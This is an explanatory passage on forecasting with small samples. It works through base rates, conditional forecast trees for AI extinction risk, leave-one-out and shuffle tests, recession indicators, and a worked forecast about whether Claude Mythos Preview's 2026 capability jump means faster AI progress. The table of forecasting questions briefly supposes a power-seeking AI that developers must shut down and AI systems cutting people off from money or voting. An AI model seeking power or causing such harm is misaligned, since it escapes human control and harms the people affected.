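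Later researchers thought the finding had been overstated. Jonathan Koehler argued in a 1996 review, the one Levi criticised, that people almost always give overall rates some weight, and that the amount depends on how the problem is presented. He also questioned whether the textbook answer is always right, since the share of Green cabs in the city may differ from their share on that street at night. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage had reported a year earlier that stating such problems as counts instead of percentages raised the share of correct reasoning from 16% to 46%. This is a good reason to ask about "100 bridges", although more than half of the answers were still wrong.

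Bar-Hillel accepts that a known share of Green cabs in that part of town could replace the share for the whole city. But she adds that if the specific rate is only an estimate, "the overall base rate cannot be discarded". Shrinkage is used for the same reason.

### Conditional trees for AI risk

Someone forecasting whether AI will cause human extinction has no past cases to count, so nearly every number has to come from judgement. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the early signs most worth watching. The institute held hour-long interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. Each gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. They then named events that would change this probability a great deal and were at least 10% likely to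 happen by some earlier date.

The institute's staff turned the suggestions into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and later about 20 minutes on each question on a shorter list. They estimated the chance of the event and the chance of extinction if it happened. Combined with their overall forecast of extinction, these two numbers give the chance of extinction if the event did not happen. A separate group of 11 experts each answered three or six questions.

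To rank the questions, McCaslin and colleagues calculated how much of a person's uncertainty the answer should remove on average. They measured uncertainty by entropy, which for a yes/no question with probability p is

H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

It is highest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. If an indicator has probability c, and the final forecast would be p₁ with it and p₀ without it, the score is

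[H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)] / H(p).

For the 40 bridges, learning whether the contractor changed has a score of 7%, and learning whether the site is tidal has a score of 4%. An indicator that would change the forecast a lot can still score low if it rarely occurs.

These were the superforecasters' five highest-scoring questions:

| Event | Average chance | Average multiplier for extinction risk | Score |
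|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people by 2050, and the response is ineffective | 6% | 23 | 6.3% |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 16% | 13 | 3.6% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | 2.5 | 1.7% |
| Developers have to shut down an expensive power-seeking AI by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 | 1.6% |
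| By 2030, experts expect extinction-level pathogens to be feasible soon, at fairly low cost | 39% | 1.9 | 1.4% |

The questions for 2030 scored on average nine times as high as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. For later dates the ratio was eleven, but this could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the interviews, because the institute screened its own questions partly for their scores but picked the platform questions by number of users.

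The ranking can depend on a single forecaster. One superforecaster thought there was a 0.5% chance that AI systems would cut many people off by 2030, but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if that happened. That gives a score of 25%. The other seven scores average about 0.5%, so without this forecaster the question would have ranked well outside the top five.

Multiplying the effects of several signs would be a serious mistake. Seven of the superforecasters later considered every combination of four of these events (all except the one about revenue). If all four happened, their average estimate of the risk would be 10.7 times as high as before. The product of the four separate multipliers in the table is about 1,400, which would raise the group's original average from 0.25% to 350%. One or two extreme answers inflate those averages, and the events overlap. A forecaster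 who expects several signs together should therefore ask about the combination.

Even the direction of an effect can depend on how the question is worded. The experts thought that AI systems cutting people off would nearly double the risk. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked why such a warning would not reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question. In a related project with many of the same people, it had asked about warnings in which AI killed many people or did great damage, and the worried group said these would lower their estimate of the risk.

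Conditional forecasts are hard to make, and many survey participants at first gave answers that could not all be true. If extinction has a 0.1% chance and the warning sign has a 5% chance, the chance of extinction given the sign cannot be above 2%, because 5% of anything higher would exceed 0.1%. Participants were asked to revise answers that failed this check. An analyst can do the same check with a calculator.

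In August 2024, Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened the extinction question to the public, along with four of the indicators and a conditional forecast for each. The earliest of the interview questions resolve in 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues still want more conditional questions, and want governments to agree in advance on signs that would make them revise their plans, such as AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks. A government that adopts such a trigger should also write down how far it expects to revise its plans.

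### Language models and outcomes they already know

The interviews took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that language models could write or screen the questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), researchers at FutureSearch, have since built a system of this kind. Its agents searched the web, wrote 1,499 varied forecasting questions, and determined the answers several months later. Earlier automated question sets had relied on regularly updated data, such as weather and share prices.

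The wait matters because a language model's training data may include reports of past events. If an analyst asks a model today whether a bridge finished in 2019 was likely to open late, its answer may come from those reports. A good score on such questions could reflect memorised outcomes rather than forecasting skill. Telling the model to ignore what happened doesn't remove the information, and deleting the bridge's name may not help if its length and location identify it. Asking about events that haven't happened yet avoids this problem, provided nobody lets the model search the web after the answer is known.

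A model used only to find analogues is supposed to know about the past, but that knowledge can bias the table. If asked for bridges that lost their contractor, it may list those that became famous for their delays, much as people nominated technologies that had jumped. The analyst should instead take every bridge from an official register and have the model look for a change of contractor in documents written before the planned opening date. She can then check a sample by hand, including some bridges where the model found no change.

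## Testing the indicator and reporting the forecast

An indicator tends to fit the cases that suggested it, however the forecaster fills in her table. She needs to know whether it would have improved forecasts of cases she had not yet counted. A dozen cases are too few to set half aside for a test, but she can leave out one at a time.

Suppose a small ministry has records of only 12 bridges. Its analyst suspects that changing a bridge's design after work begins makes a long delay more likely.

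| Bridges | Design changed | More than a year late |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | yes | yes |
| E | yes | no |
| F | no | yes |
| G to L (six bridges) | no | no |

### Leaving out one bridge at a time

She first removes bridge A and forecasts it from the other 11. Four of the 11 opened late, so her forecast without the indicator is 36%. Four of the 11 had a changed design, and three of those opened late. With a prior strength of 4, her forecast with the indicator is (3 + 4 × 0.364)/(4 + 4), or 56%. She then puts A back, removes B, and continues until she has forecast all 12. She has to recalculate the overall rate each time, because otherwise each bridge's outcome would affect its own forecast.

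The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for late, 0 for not late), averaged over the bridges. The log score is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability she gave to what happened. Lower scores are better on both measures.

| | Without the indicator | With the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.289 | 0.210 |
| Log score | 0.775 | 0.630 |

Without shrinkage, the Brier score with the indicator would be slightly better, at 0.201, but the log score would be infinite. When she leaves out F, none of the other six bridges with an unchanged design opened late, so she would forecast a 0% chance of F opening late, which it did.

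The overall rate scores 0.289, so it seems to do worse than a forecast of 50% for every bridge, which would score 0.25. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2024) explains why. Removing a late bridge lowers the rate among the rest to 36%, and removing one that was not late raises it to 45%, so the forecast always moves away from the removed bridge's outcome. The gap between the two rates is 1/(N − 1), which is 9 points for 12 cases. This bias most affects the scores of forecasts close to the overall rate, so it makes weak shrinkage look better than it is.

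Their remedy is to also remove a randomly chosen case with the opposite outcome, so that the other ten bridges always have a late rate of 40%. Averaged over all possible choices, the Brier scores become 0.243 without the indicator and 0.181 with it. The indicator still helps, but by 0.06 instead of 0.08. In the larger technology table, the same correction lowers the total error of full pooling from 9.58 to 9.08, which is still far above the best total of 7.43.

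### Shuffling the labels

A useless indicator can also improve the score by luck. To see how often, the analyst keeps the outcomes fixed and reassigns the five "design changed" labels among the 12 bridges. There are only 792 ways to do this, so a computer can try them all. With a larger table, she would try a few thousand random shuffles.

| Late bridges among the five labelled | Number of shuffles | Brier score with the indicator |
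|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 | 0.185 |
| 1 | 175 | 0.284 |
| 2 | 350 | 0.322 |
| 3 | 210 | 0.297 |
| 4 (the real table) | 35 | 0.210 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.061 |

In 232 of the 792 shuffles (29%), the meaningless labels scored better than the 0.289 she got without an indicator, so a better leave-one-out score is weak evidence by itself. Fewer shuffles score at least as well as the real labels. If she wrote down beforehand that design changes cause delay, only the last two rows count, for a total of 36 shuffles (4.5%). If she would also have reported that design changes prevent delay, the first row counts too, raising the share to 7.2%.

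The table also shows how strong an indicator's effect has to be before it improves the forecasts. If three of the five bridges with a changed design and two of the other seven had opened late, the rates of late opening would have been 60% and 29%, and using the indicator would have made her forecasts slightly worse.

### Leaving out whole groups

Suppose A, B and C all belong to one motorway, and the government moved its route, which changed all three designs and delayed all three bridges. If the analyst removes only A, her forecast still draws on B and C, which were delayed for the same reason. She should remove all three together. One of the two remaining bridges with a changed design opened late, compared with two of the nine remaining bridges overall, and her forecast for A falls from 56% to 31%.

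If she also counts the motorway as one case, she has ten cases, three of them late. The Brier score is 0.259 without the indicator and 0.240 with it, so most of the improvement has gone. There are now 120 ways to shuffle the three labels among the ten cases, and at least two labels land on late cases in 22 of them (18%), so that result is no longer surprising.

The same applies to the technology table. A forecaster testing metric types should leave out all the structure-height trends together, because one pyramid produced a jump in three of them.

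### The cost of searching

The 4.5% also assumes that the analyst tested one indicator. Suppose she had tried 20 useless ones, each with a 5% chance of passing. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64%.

On average one of the 20 will pass, and it will probably be the one she writes about. The count has to include every fact she looked at and dropped.

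The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of indicators searched, 20, which gives 0.25%. With the 12 bridges counted separately, only a perfect split would pass, because it occurs in 1 of 792 shuffles (0.13%) and the next best result in 4.5%. With the motorway counted once, even a perfect split has a 1 in 120 chance (0.83%), so no indicator could pass.

Dividing the threshold is too strict when the indicators overlap, as a change of contractor and a change of site manager do. She can instead shuffle the outcomes many times, repeat the whole search after each shuffle, and record the best score each time. If the best score from the real table is no better than most of these, the search has given no good evidence for any of the indicators.

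For the performance proxies, 3.7% of random shuffles would also give six trends without a large jump. But the forecaster could have noticed a pattern like this in any of four rows, which raises the chance to about 15% (four times 3.7%), before adjusting for overlap. This supports shrinking the 0% toward the overall rate rather than reporting it unchanged.

### Recession signals with perfect records

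Forecasters of US recessions have few past cases and many possible indicators. The best known is the yield curve, which compares the interest rates on long-term and short-term government debt and inverts when short-term rates are higher. In January 2023, just after the curve had inverted for the ninth time, Campbell Harvey, the economist who had linked it to growth, said it was "8 for 8" in predicting recessions since 1968, with no false alarms (BNN Bloomberg, *Pioneering yield curve economist sees US able to dodge recession*, 2023).

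Eight out of eight gives an exact 95% interval of 63 to 100%. Laplace's rule, which shrinks the estimate toward 50%, gives 90%, but the overall rate is a better value to shrink toward. Eight recessions began in the 54 years from 1968 to 2021, so a random two-year window had roughly a 30% chance of containing the start of one.

There is also a case for counting fewer successes. Harvey (2022) notes in *The Term Structure and World Economic Growth* that four recessions had come since he submitted an article on the indicator in 1990. The yield curve inverted before each one. These four are a better test of the indicator because nobody could have used them to choose it.

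| Prior strength m | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 | 8 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no shrinkage) | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| 2 | 86% | 77% | 78% |
| 4 | 77% | 65% | 71% |
| 10 | 61% | 50% | 58% |

A forecaster in late 2022 could reasonably have put the chance of a recession anywhere from 60 to 90%, and under almost every choice a recession would have been more likely than not. But even when the chance is 77%, about one forecast in four will be a false alarm.

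The second signal is the Sahm rule, which the economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019, in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, as an automatic trigger for payments to households. As FRED's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* defines it, the rule signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate is at least 0.50 percentage points above its lowest value in the previous 12 months. The rule had an excellent record, but nearly all of it predated the 2019 proposal. The only recession between then and 2024 was the pandemic one, which was obvious without the rule because unemployment rose from 3.5% to 14.8% in two months.

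The Sahm rule measure stood at 0.43 in June 2024 and 0.53 in July. Daniel (2024), in *This recession indicator is flashing red*, reported the signal on 2 August, along with Sahm's view that "this time really could be different". The Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger* (2024) pointed out that no theory requires a recession at the rule's threshold and that the link between the rule and recessions comes from a small sample.

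No recession followed. Bovino (2026), U.S. Bank's chief economist, counts this in the commentary *Balancing act* as the Sahm rule's first failure on record and the first false positive since 1959 for the gap between ten-year and three-month rates, which stayed inverted for 26 months. In November 2026 unemployment was 4%, and new claims for unemployment benefit had just fallen to their lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). The economy lost 6,000 jobs that month, and the committee that dates US recessions takes about six months to announce one, so a recession may have started very recently, though too late for either signal to count as correct.

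A signal can't be proved wrong if it has no deadline. About 20 months into the inversion, Harvey was still telling the CFA Institute that the indicator was "eight out of eight with no false signals". The bank BMO did set a deadline. It found that the ten-year rate had fallen below the two-year rate 11 to 23 months before each of the last five recessions before the pandemic, so the inversion of July 2022 implied a recession by June 2024.

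The two failures should count as closer to one than two. Bovino explains the yield curve's failure by saying that households and firms had locked in low rates and built up savings, so higher interest rates slowed the economy without causing a recession. That is plausible, and such a fact might have justified a lower forecast in 2022. But her remedy is to add new measures to the dashboard, including the financing of AI data centres. These measures have almost no track record, and she concedes that their danger levels are less clear-cut.

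### How perfect records fare on the next case

In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025), the economist Pascal Michaillat measured how easily a search can produce an indicator with a perfect record. He built 95,832 indicators by smoothing and combining just two series, unemployment and job vacancies. He kept those that, with suitable thresholds, detected every recession since 1929 without a false alarm, then checked how many were still perfect after the next episode.

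| Next episode | Perfect before it | Still perfect after it |
|---|---|---|
| Two recessions, 1980–1982 | 5,797 | 1,974 (34%) |
| Recession of 1990–1991 | 1,974 | 1,930 (98%) |
| Recession of 2001 | 1,930 | 1,917 (99%) |
| Recession of 2008–2009 | 1,917 | 1,917 (100%) |
| Recession of 2020 | 1,917 | 1,521 (79%) |
| Slowdown of 2023–2024 (no recession) | 1,521 | 1,028 (68%) |

Many of these indicators are near copies of one another, so they tend to pass or fail together. Still, a third of those with a perfect record on 15 recessions failed on the next episode. One that failed was the indicator that Michaillat's procedure would have used from 1995 onwards. It would have detected three recessions in a row before they were officially announced, but it then gave a 100% chance of a recession in July 2024.

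He also compared 34 ways of choosing among the perfect indicators, testing each on episodes that were not used to make the choice. Choosing the indicators that gave the earliest warnings in past data did worst, although designers of such rules often promote them for warning early.

After retraining, the procedure selects an indicator that gives a recession probability of 0% for August 2026. It also gives 0% throughout the 2023–2024 slowdown, but only because its lower threshold has risen to 0.47 points, the indicator's peak in that slowdown. Retraining therefore restores the perfect record but adds no successful forecasts to it.

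Other searches have found even more. *Recession Detection Using Real Time GDP Data* (2026) reports 137,457 perfect rules for the United States between 1947 and 2021, and *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) reports 1,844,564 for Japan. When so many rules have a perfect record, that record is weak evidence that any one of them is reliable.

New data are a better test. OECD's *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) tested the Sahm rule in other countries and found that it missed some recessions and that its performance varied considerably. Adjusting the rule until it fits again is less convincing. Mint's *How to interpret the pain at the edge of America’s labour market* describes a version based on young and Black workers that signaled the past few recessions, excluding the pandemic, earlier than the original did. It crossed its threshold in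 August 2025, but a year later Michaillat's indicator still showed no recession.

### Significant variables that predict little

With thousands of cases, a forecaster can make the opposite mistake and keep an indicator just because its effect is statistically significant. Ward, Greenhill and Bakke (2010), in *The perils of policy by p-value*, argue that research on civil war had produced many significant results but little help in anticipating wars. They re-examined two prominent models. At a 50% probability threshold, James Fearon and David Laitin's model predicted none of 107 outbreaks, and Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler's predicted 3 of 46, with 5 false alarms. Removing several of the significant variables hardly changed how well the models predicted.

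A 50% threshold is strict for an event as rare as the outbreak of civil war in a given country and year. A model that raised the estimated chance from 1% to 20% would be very useful and would still miss it. The result for the individual variables is more informative, and an invented example shows how it can happen. Suppose war breaks out in 2.5% of 3,000 country-years with some feature and in 1.5% of 3,000 without it. A difference that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, yet using the feature lowers the Brier score only from 0.01960 to 0.01958.

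*Prediction and cross validation* (Kindel, 2016) describes the problem as overfitting, which means fitting a model to the accidents of past data. Overfitting is only part of the problem here, because the feature in this example has a real effect and still barely helps. *Toward a new generation of conflict prediction* (Ward, 2013) describes a later model that makes monthly forecasts up to six months ahead, and reports that it is about as accurate on new months as on old ones. Comparing accuracy on new and old data is worth doing for any model.

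### A form for the report

A reader can check a forecast only if the forecaster writes down what went into it. She might have filled in a form for the yield curve in November 2022 as follows.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event and deadline | A US recession begins by November 2024 |
| Overall rate | About 30% for a two-year window |
| Counts in the cell | 8 of 8 inversions, of which 4 came after the indicator was published |
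| Search | Many other indicators exist; this one has a published theory behind it |
| Method | Shrinkage towards the overall rate, prior strength 4 |
| Forecast | 77% |
| Sensitivity | 86% with prior strength 2, 61% with 10; 65% if only the 4 later cases count |
| What would change it | No recession by April 2024 lowers it to about 63% |

The last entry uses BMO's average lag of 17 months. If half of the recessions that follow an inversion begin within that time, then after 17 months without one, the original 0.77 for a recession falls to 0.385, and the 0.23 for no recession stays the same. The probability of a recession is then 0.385/(0.385 + 0.23), or 63%. If she used likelihood ratios instead of shrinkage, she would give the ratio and its source in place of the prior strength.

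With this form, there is also less reason to report the indicator as all-or-nothing. In November 2023 the Sahm measure stood at 0.33, well short of its threshold. Axios' *Why higher U.S. unemployment is a worry* (2023) cited research that put the historical odds of a current or imminent recession at 40% for readings in that range. Reporting those odds is more useful than reporting "no signal". Similarly, a move from 0.43 to 0.53 crosses the threshold but should not turn a calm forecast into an alarming one.

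A single number is enough when every reasonable entry in the sensitivity row leads to the same decision. When the entries fall on both sides of a threshold, the forecaster should publish their range as well as her best estimate. For bridges with a new contractor, the forecast fell from 69% to 53% as the prior strength rose from 2 to 10. The ministry should hire its ferry if the forecast is above 60%, so it needs to know that the decision depends on the assumed prior strength. The forecaster should publish this range rather than the interval of 28 to 99% from the five bridges alone, which ignores the other 35.

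She should drop an indicator that she found by searching if it does no better than shuffled labels, or if she cannot observe it before the outcome. She should be slower to drop one that she predicted in advance for a good reason. The design changes did not pass the test once she counted the motorway as a single case, but a test on ten cases would miss many real effects. She can keep such an indicator with a high prior strength, so that it moves the forecast only a little until more bridges open.

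## A worked forecast: the jump of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a language model so good at breaking into software that the company gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. On Anthropic's own scale, the model arrived about five months early. People who follow AI began to argue about whether progress had sped up permanently, but they had at most two earlier jumps to compare this one with.

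A forecaster could have answered them at the end of that month with the methods for small cells. The forecast below is an illustration made with hindsight, and some of its numbers are judgements that may have been influenced by knowing the result.

### How far ahead the model was

Anthropic scores its models with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Both versions use one large table of scores to estimate every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty together. Anthropic adds internal benchmarks, so its points differ from Epoch's.

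Anthropic fitted a straight line to the scores of its eight frontier models up to Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February. The line rises by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview lies 5.8 points above it. These figures come from the system card (the test results a company publishes with a model) for a later model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a reader quotes them in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay about the jump. At the old pace, a gain of 5.8 points would take 5.8/13.6 of a year, or 5.1 months.

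Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes the jump as a change of slope instead. Anthropic split its trend at each of the three previous models and divided the slope after the break by the slope before it. The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the pace rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Opus 4.6.

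The higher ratio is alarming, but a one-off jump would also produce a high ratio at first. Suppose Opus 4.6 lay on the old line, Mythos Preview moved the line up by 5.8 points, and every later model progressed at the old 13.6 points a year. The average slope from Opus 4.6 to a point τ years later would then be

13.6 + 5.8/τ.

| Time since Opus 4.6 | Apparent slope (points a year) | Ratio to the old slope |
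|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 48 | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 31 | 2.3 |
| 1 year | 19 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 16.5 | 1.2 |

Two months after Opus 4.6, forecasters therefore cannot tell from a steep slope whether the pace has changed lastingly or there was a single step up. The slope also depends on the announcement date. Anthropic's staff had used an early version of Mythos Preview since 24 February, and the slope would have been far lower if the company had announced the same model in June.

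The forecaster needs an event that a single jump cannot trigger. She could ask whether Anthropic will release a model by the end of September 2026 that beats Mythos Preview on Anthropic's own index. The gain would have to average at least 20 points a year, about one and a half times the old pace. It is measured from Mythos Preview, so the jump to that model does not count toward it.

### Two readings of the same scores

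Not everyone agreed that there had been a jump. Epoch AI had published no score for Mythos Preview, but Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports an outside estimate of about 161 on Epoch's scale. The line Epoch later fitted to the best models of all companies gives 159.5 for 7 April, with a 90% prediction interval from 156.6 to 164.1. By that estimate, Mythos Preview was about a month ahead of the line, which is not unusual.

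A reader of Todd's post pointed out that both readings use the same data. The outside estimate converts Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so it is not a second measurement. The two readings differ mainly in what they compare the model with. In Epoch's table, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were 4.3 and 2.2 points below the industry's line at release. If Anthropic had been behind the industry, a model could be five months ahead of Anthropic's past trend and still be roughly level with the industry.

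There was also an error in the scaling. Epoch sets its scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. Todd had heard that Anthropic mistakenly gave the 130 to the improved Sonnet of October 2024, which Epoch puts at 134.3. If Anthropic kept GPT-5 at 150, it stretched a gap of 15.7 points to 20, and the scores of all models above GPT-5 are too high. A reported 161 would then be 150 + 11 × 15.7/20, or 158.6, slightly below Epoch's line. Todd writes that the outside estimate corrects for only part of the error, so the right figure is probably between the two.

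Measuring the jump in months avoids most of this problem. A stretched scale inflates both the 5.8-point jump and the 13.6-point yearly rate by the same factor, so the model is still 5.1 months ahead of Anthropic's own line.

Two doubts remain. Anthropic may have tuned the model more closely to its internal benchmarks, as *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests. The two indexes may also weight skills differently. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and multi-step computer work, while the high end of Epoch's depends more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's because programming skill matters more than mathematics to whether AI can speed up its own development.

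### Two earlier jumps

Epoch AI separates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, from earlier models, and fits a trend line to the record-setters of each kind. The line rises by 6 points a year for the earlier models and by 14 for the reasoning models. In two past cases, a model landed well above the trend.

| First model of the jump | Points above the older line | Best score at release | Best score a year later | Gain |
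|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 3.2 | 126.2 | 126.5 | 0.3 |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | 4.0 | 136.6 | 150.0 | 13.4 |

The frontier hardly moved for a year after GPT-4. By the time Claude 3 Opus narrowly passed GPT-4, the best score was 2.7 points below the trend line, so GPT-4's jump had in effect brought forward the following year's progress. After o1-mini, which was released with o1-preview as OpenAI's first reasoning models, the frontier rose more than twice as fast as before.

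One of two past jumps therefore led to a faster pace. The GPT-4 case is weaker because Epoch's line for the older models begins with GPT-4. GPT-4's distance above that line depends on models that appeared later, so a forecaster in March 2023 could not have calculated it.

The obvious second indicator is the cause of the jump. A company can get a better model sooner by using far more computing power, but it cannot multiply that amount every few months. A new method can keep producing gains as people learn to use it. If GPT-4 was mainly a larger training run and the reasoning models mainly a new method, the compute cell has 0 of 1 and the method cell has 1 of 1. The exact 95% intervals are 0 to 97.5% for compute and 2.5 to 100% for methods, so the split adds almost no information.

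Even the label is doubtful, because some of what looks like a new method was extra compute used at a different stage. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that companies made several changes within a few months of the first reasoning models. They let models compute for longer before answering and made heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

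AI Impacts' 38 historical trends are a wider reference class. Twenty had a jump of ten years or more, and the ten trends that looked sometimes linear and sometimes exponential all had jumps. So growth may have switched between linear and exponential in up to half of the trends that jumped. The true share is probably lower, since some of the switches may have come before the jump, and a jump can itself make a curve look bent. A forecaster who guesses that half of those ten sped up after the jump would use 5 of 20, or 25%.

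### The age of the trend

A forecaster with no usable analogues can fall back on the age of the trend. Suppose she comes upon a trend at a random moment in its life, when it is T months old. The share of its life that has passed is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The trend will end within the next t months if that share is above T/(T + t), so the chance is

t/(T + t).

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls this idea Lindy's law. In its example, a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago is very unlikely to erupt in the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago might well. The essay dates the current era of AI to 2019 and puts the chance that the trend changes within two years at 22%, which matches 2/(7 + 2).

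The window for Mythos Preview is five months, from the end of April to the end of September. The result depends on when the forecaster thinks the trend began.

| Start of the trend | Age in April 2026 | Chance of a change within 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 84 months | 6% |
| Start of 2023 | 40 months | 11% |
| April 2024 | 24 months | 17% |
| First reasoning models | 20 months | 20% |

Anthropic's own line starts with Claude 3 Opus at the end of February 2024. That makes it just over 24 months old, so 17% is a reasonable figure.

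The formula's 17% has two faults, one that makes it too high and one that makes it too low. It covers a change of any kind, and *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* is mostly about people who wrongly expected a slowdown, in birth rates, solar power and AI. If speeding up and slowing down are equally likely, the chance of a faster pace is only 9%. But the formula also assumes that the forecaster comes upon the trend at a random moment, when in fact she is asking because a model has just broken it. The 25% from AI Impacts' trends takes account of a jump. Since 17% happens to lie halfway between 9% and 25%, she can use it as a rough overall rate.

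### Evidence about the cause

By the end of April the forecaster also knew the models' prices. Opus 4.7 cost $5 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $25 per million output tokens, the same as Opus 4.6, according to the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much, and Todd infers from this that the model was about five times as large. This suggests that the jump belongs in the compute cell and that Anthropic could not soon repeat it.

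Anthropic's account suggests otherwise. The company interviewed the people who built the model and credited the gains it could identify to human research. It withheld the details as research-sensitive, though it told outside reviewers more. If Anthropic is right, a discovery contributed to the jump, and later models might improve on that discovery. A larger training run could also have contributed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes a guess by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that Mythos Preview took about 10^27 arithmetic operations to train, roughly what the industry's long-run trend implied. That could still have been a large increase for Anthropic.

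Nine days after the announcement, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 to the public and conceded that it was weaker than Mythos Preview (Axios, *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos*, 2026). Opus 4.7 scored only 1 point above the old trend line. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi took this as support for the view that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. A reader of *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* concluded that Mythos Preview had probably not sped up Anthropic's research enough to boost its next model.

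The second conclusion is weak because the two announcements were nine days apart, which left Mythos Preview little time to help. The first is stronger, though a smaller model could fall on the old trend line even if progress at the frontier had sped up.

### Whether AI was speeding up its own research

A lasting acceleration would be most plausible if Mythos Preview made Anthropic's researchers much faster. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them than working with no AI, the geometric mean of their answers was about 4 times. Todd distrusts this figure because an earlier study by the research group METR found that programmers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. He cites Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 times.

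When researchers become more productive, AI development speeds up by a smaller factor, because they still have to wait for computing power. Greenblatt thinks a fourfold gain in productivity would make overall progress about 1.75 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it observed, or roughly a fortyfold gain.

These estimates differ more than they appear to. If the pace grows as a power of productivity, Greenblatt's figures imply an exponent of ln 1.75/ln 4, or 0.40, and Anthropic's imply ln 2/ln 40, or 0.19. With the higher exponent, a 5.6-fold productivity gain would double the pace, compared with the 40-fold gain in Anthropic's figures.

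The forecast depends less on which side is right, because both compare Mythos Preview with no AI at all. Anthropic's researchers already had Opus 4.6, which they had said made them about twice as productive. Even with the higher exponent, going from 2 times to 4 times as productive would raise the pace by a factor of 2^0.40, or about 1.3, which is below the 1.5 that would count as a yes.

Todd lists five signs to watch over the following three months:

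- how long a task Mythos Preview can complete with 80% reliability on METR's tests
- whether the next one or two big releases are above trend on the capabilities index
- whether Anthropic's revenue keeps growing at its faster rate
- better estimates of how much AI helps researchers
- whether the price of computing power keeps rising

Revenue already seemed to be accelerating. The combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's growing share of the total. If OpenAI grows 3.5 times a year and Anthropic 10 times, total growth is 4.8 times when Anthropic has a fifth of the revenue and 7.4 times when it has three-fifths, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. The cost of renting AI chips had also risen by 30% in four months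 after years of falling. This shows strong demand, but one very good model can raise demand just as quickly as the start of a faster trend can.

Todd thought the most likely explanations were a fluke or catch-up, and an unusually large increase in compute. He could not rule out that models were learning general skills that would keep accelerating, or that AI was speeding up research.

### The forecast

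The forecaster can now put the numbers together:

1. The overall rate is 17%, from the age of the trend.
2. One of the two earlier jumps led to a faster pace. With a prior strength of 4, shrinkage gives (1 + 4 × 0.172)/(2 + 4), or 28%.
3. She judges that a much higher price would come with 75 of 100 one-off jumps and 45 of 100 lasting ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.6. For Opus 4.7's return to the old line she uses 0.7.
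4. Both signs partly reflect the size of Mythos Preview, so she uses 0.5 for the pair, rather than the product of 0.42.
5. The odds fall from 0.39 to 0.20, which gives a 16% chance of a faster pace.

She leaves Todd's other signs out of the sum, because in April they favoured neither answer by much.

| Change to the calculation | Forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| Overall rate of 9% (upward changes only) | 13% |
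| Overall rate of 25% (AI Impacts' trends) | 20% |
| Both earlier jumps left out | 9% |
| Prior strength of 2 | 20% |
| Prior strength of 10 | 13% |
| Price and Opus 4.7 left out | 28% |
| Cases split by cause, Mythos Preview two-thirds likely to belong with compute | 20% |
| Cases split by cause, Mythos Preview certain to belong with new methods | 34% |

The last two rows leave out the likelihood ratios because the forecaster has already used the price and Opus 4.7 to decide on the cause. She would report 16%, with a range of about 9 to 34%. A return to the old pace is more likely in every row, but even a one-in-ten chance of much faster progress is large enough to matter for planning.

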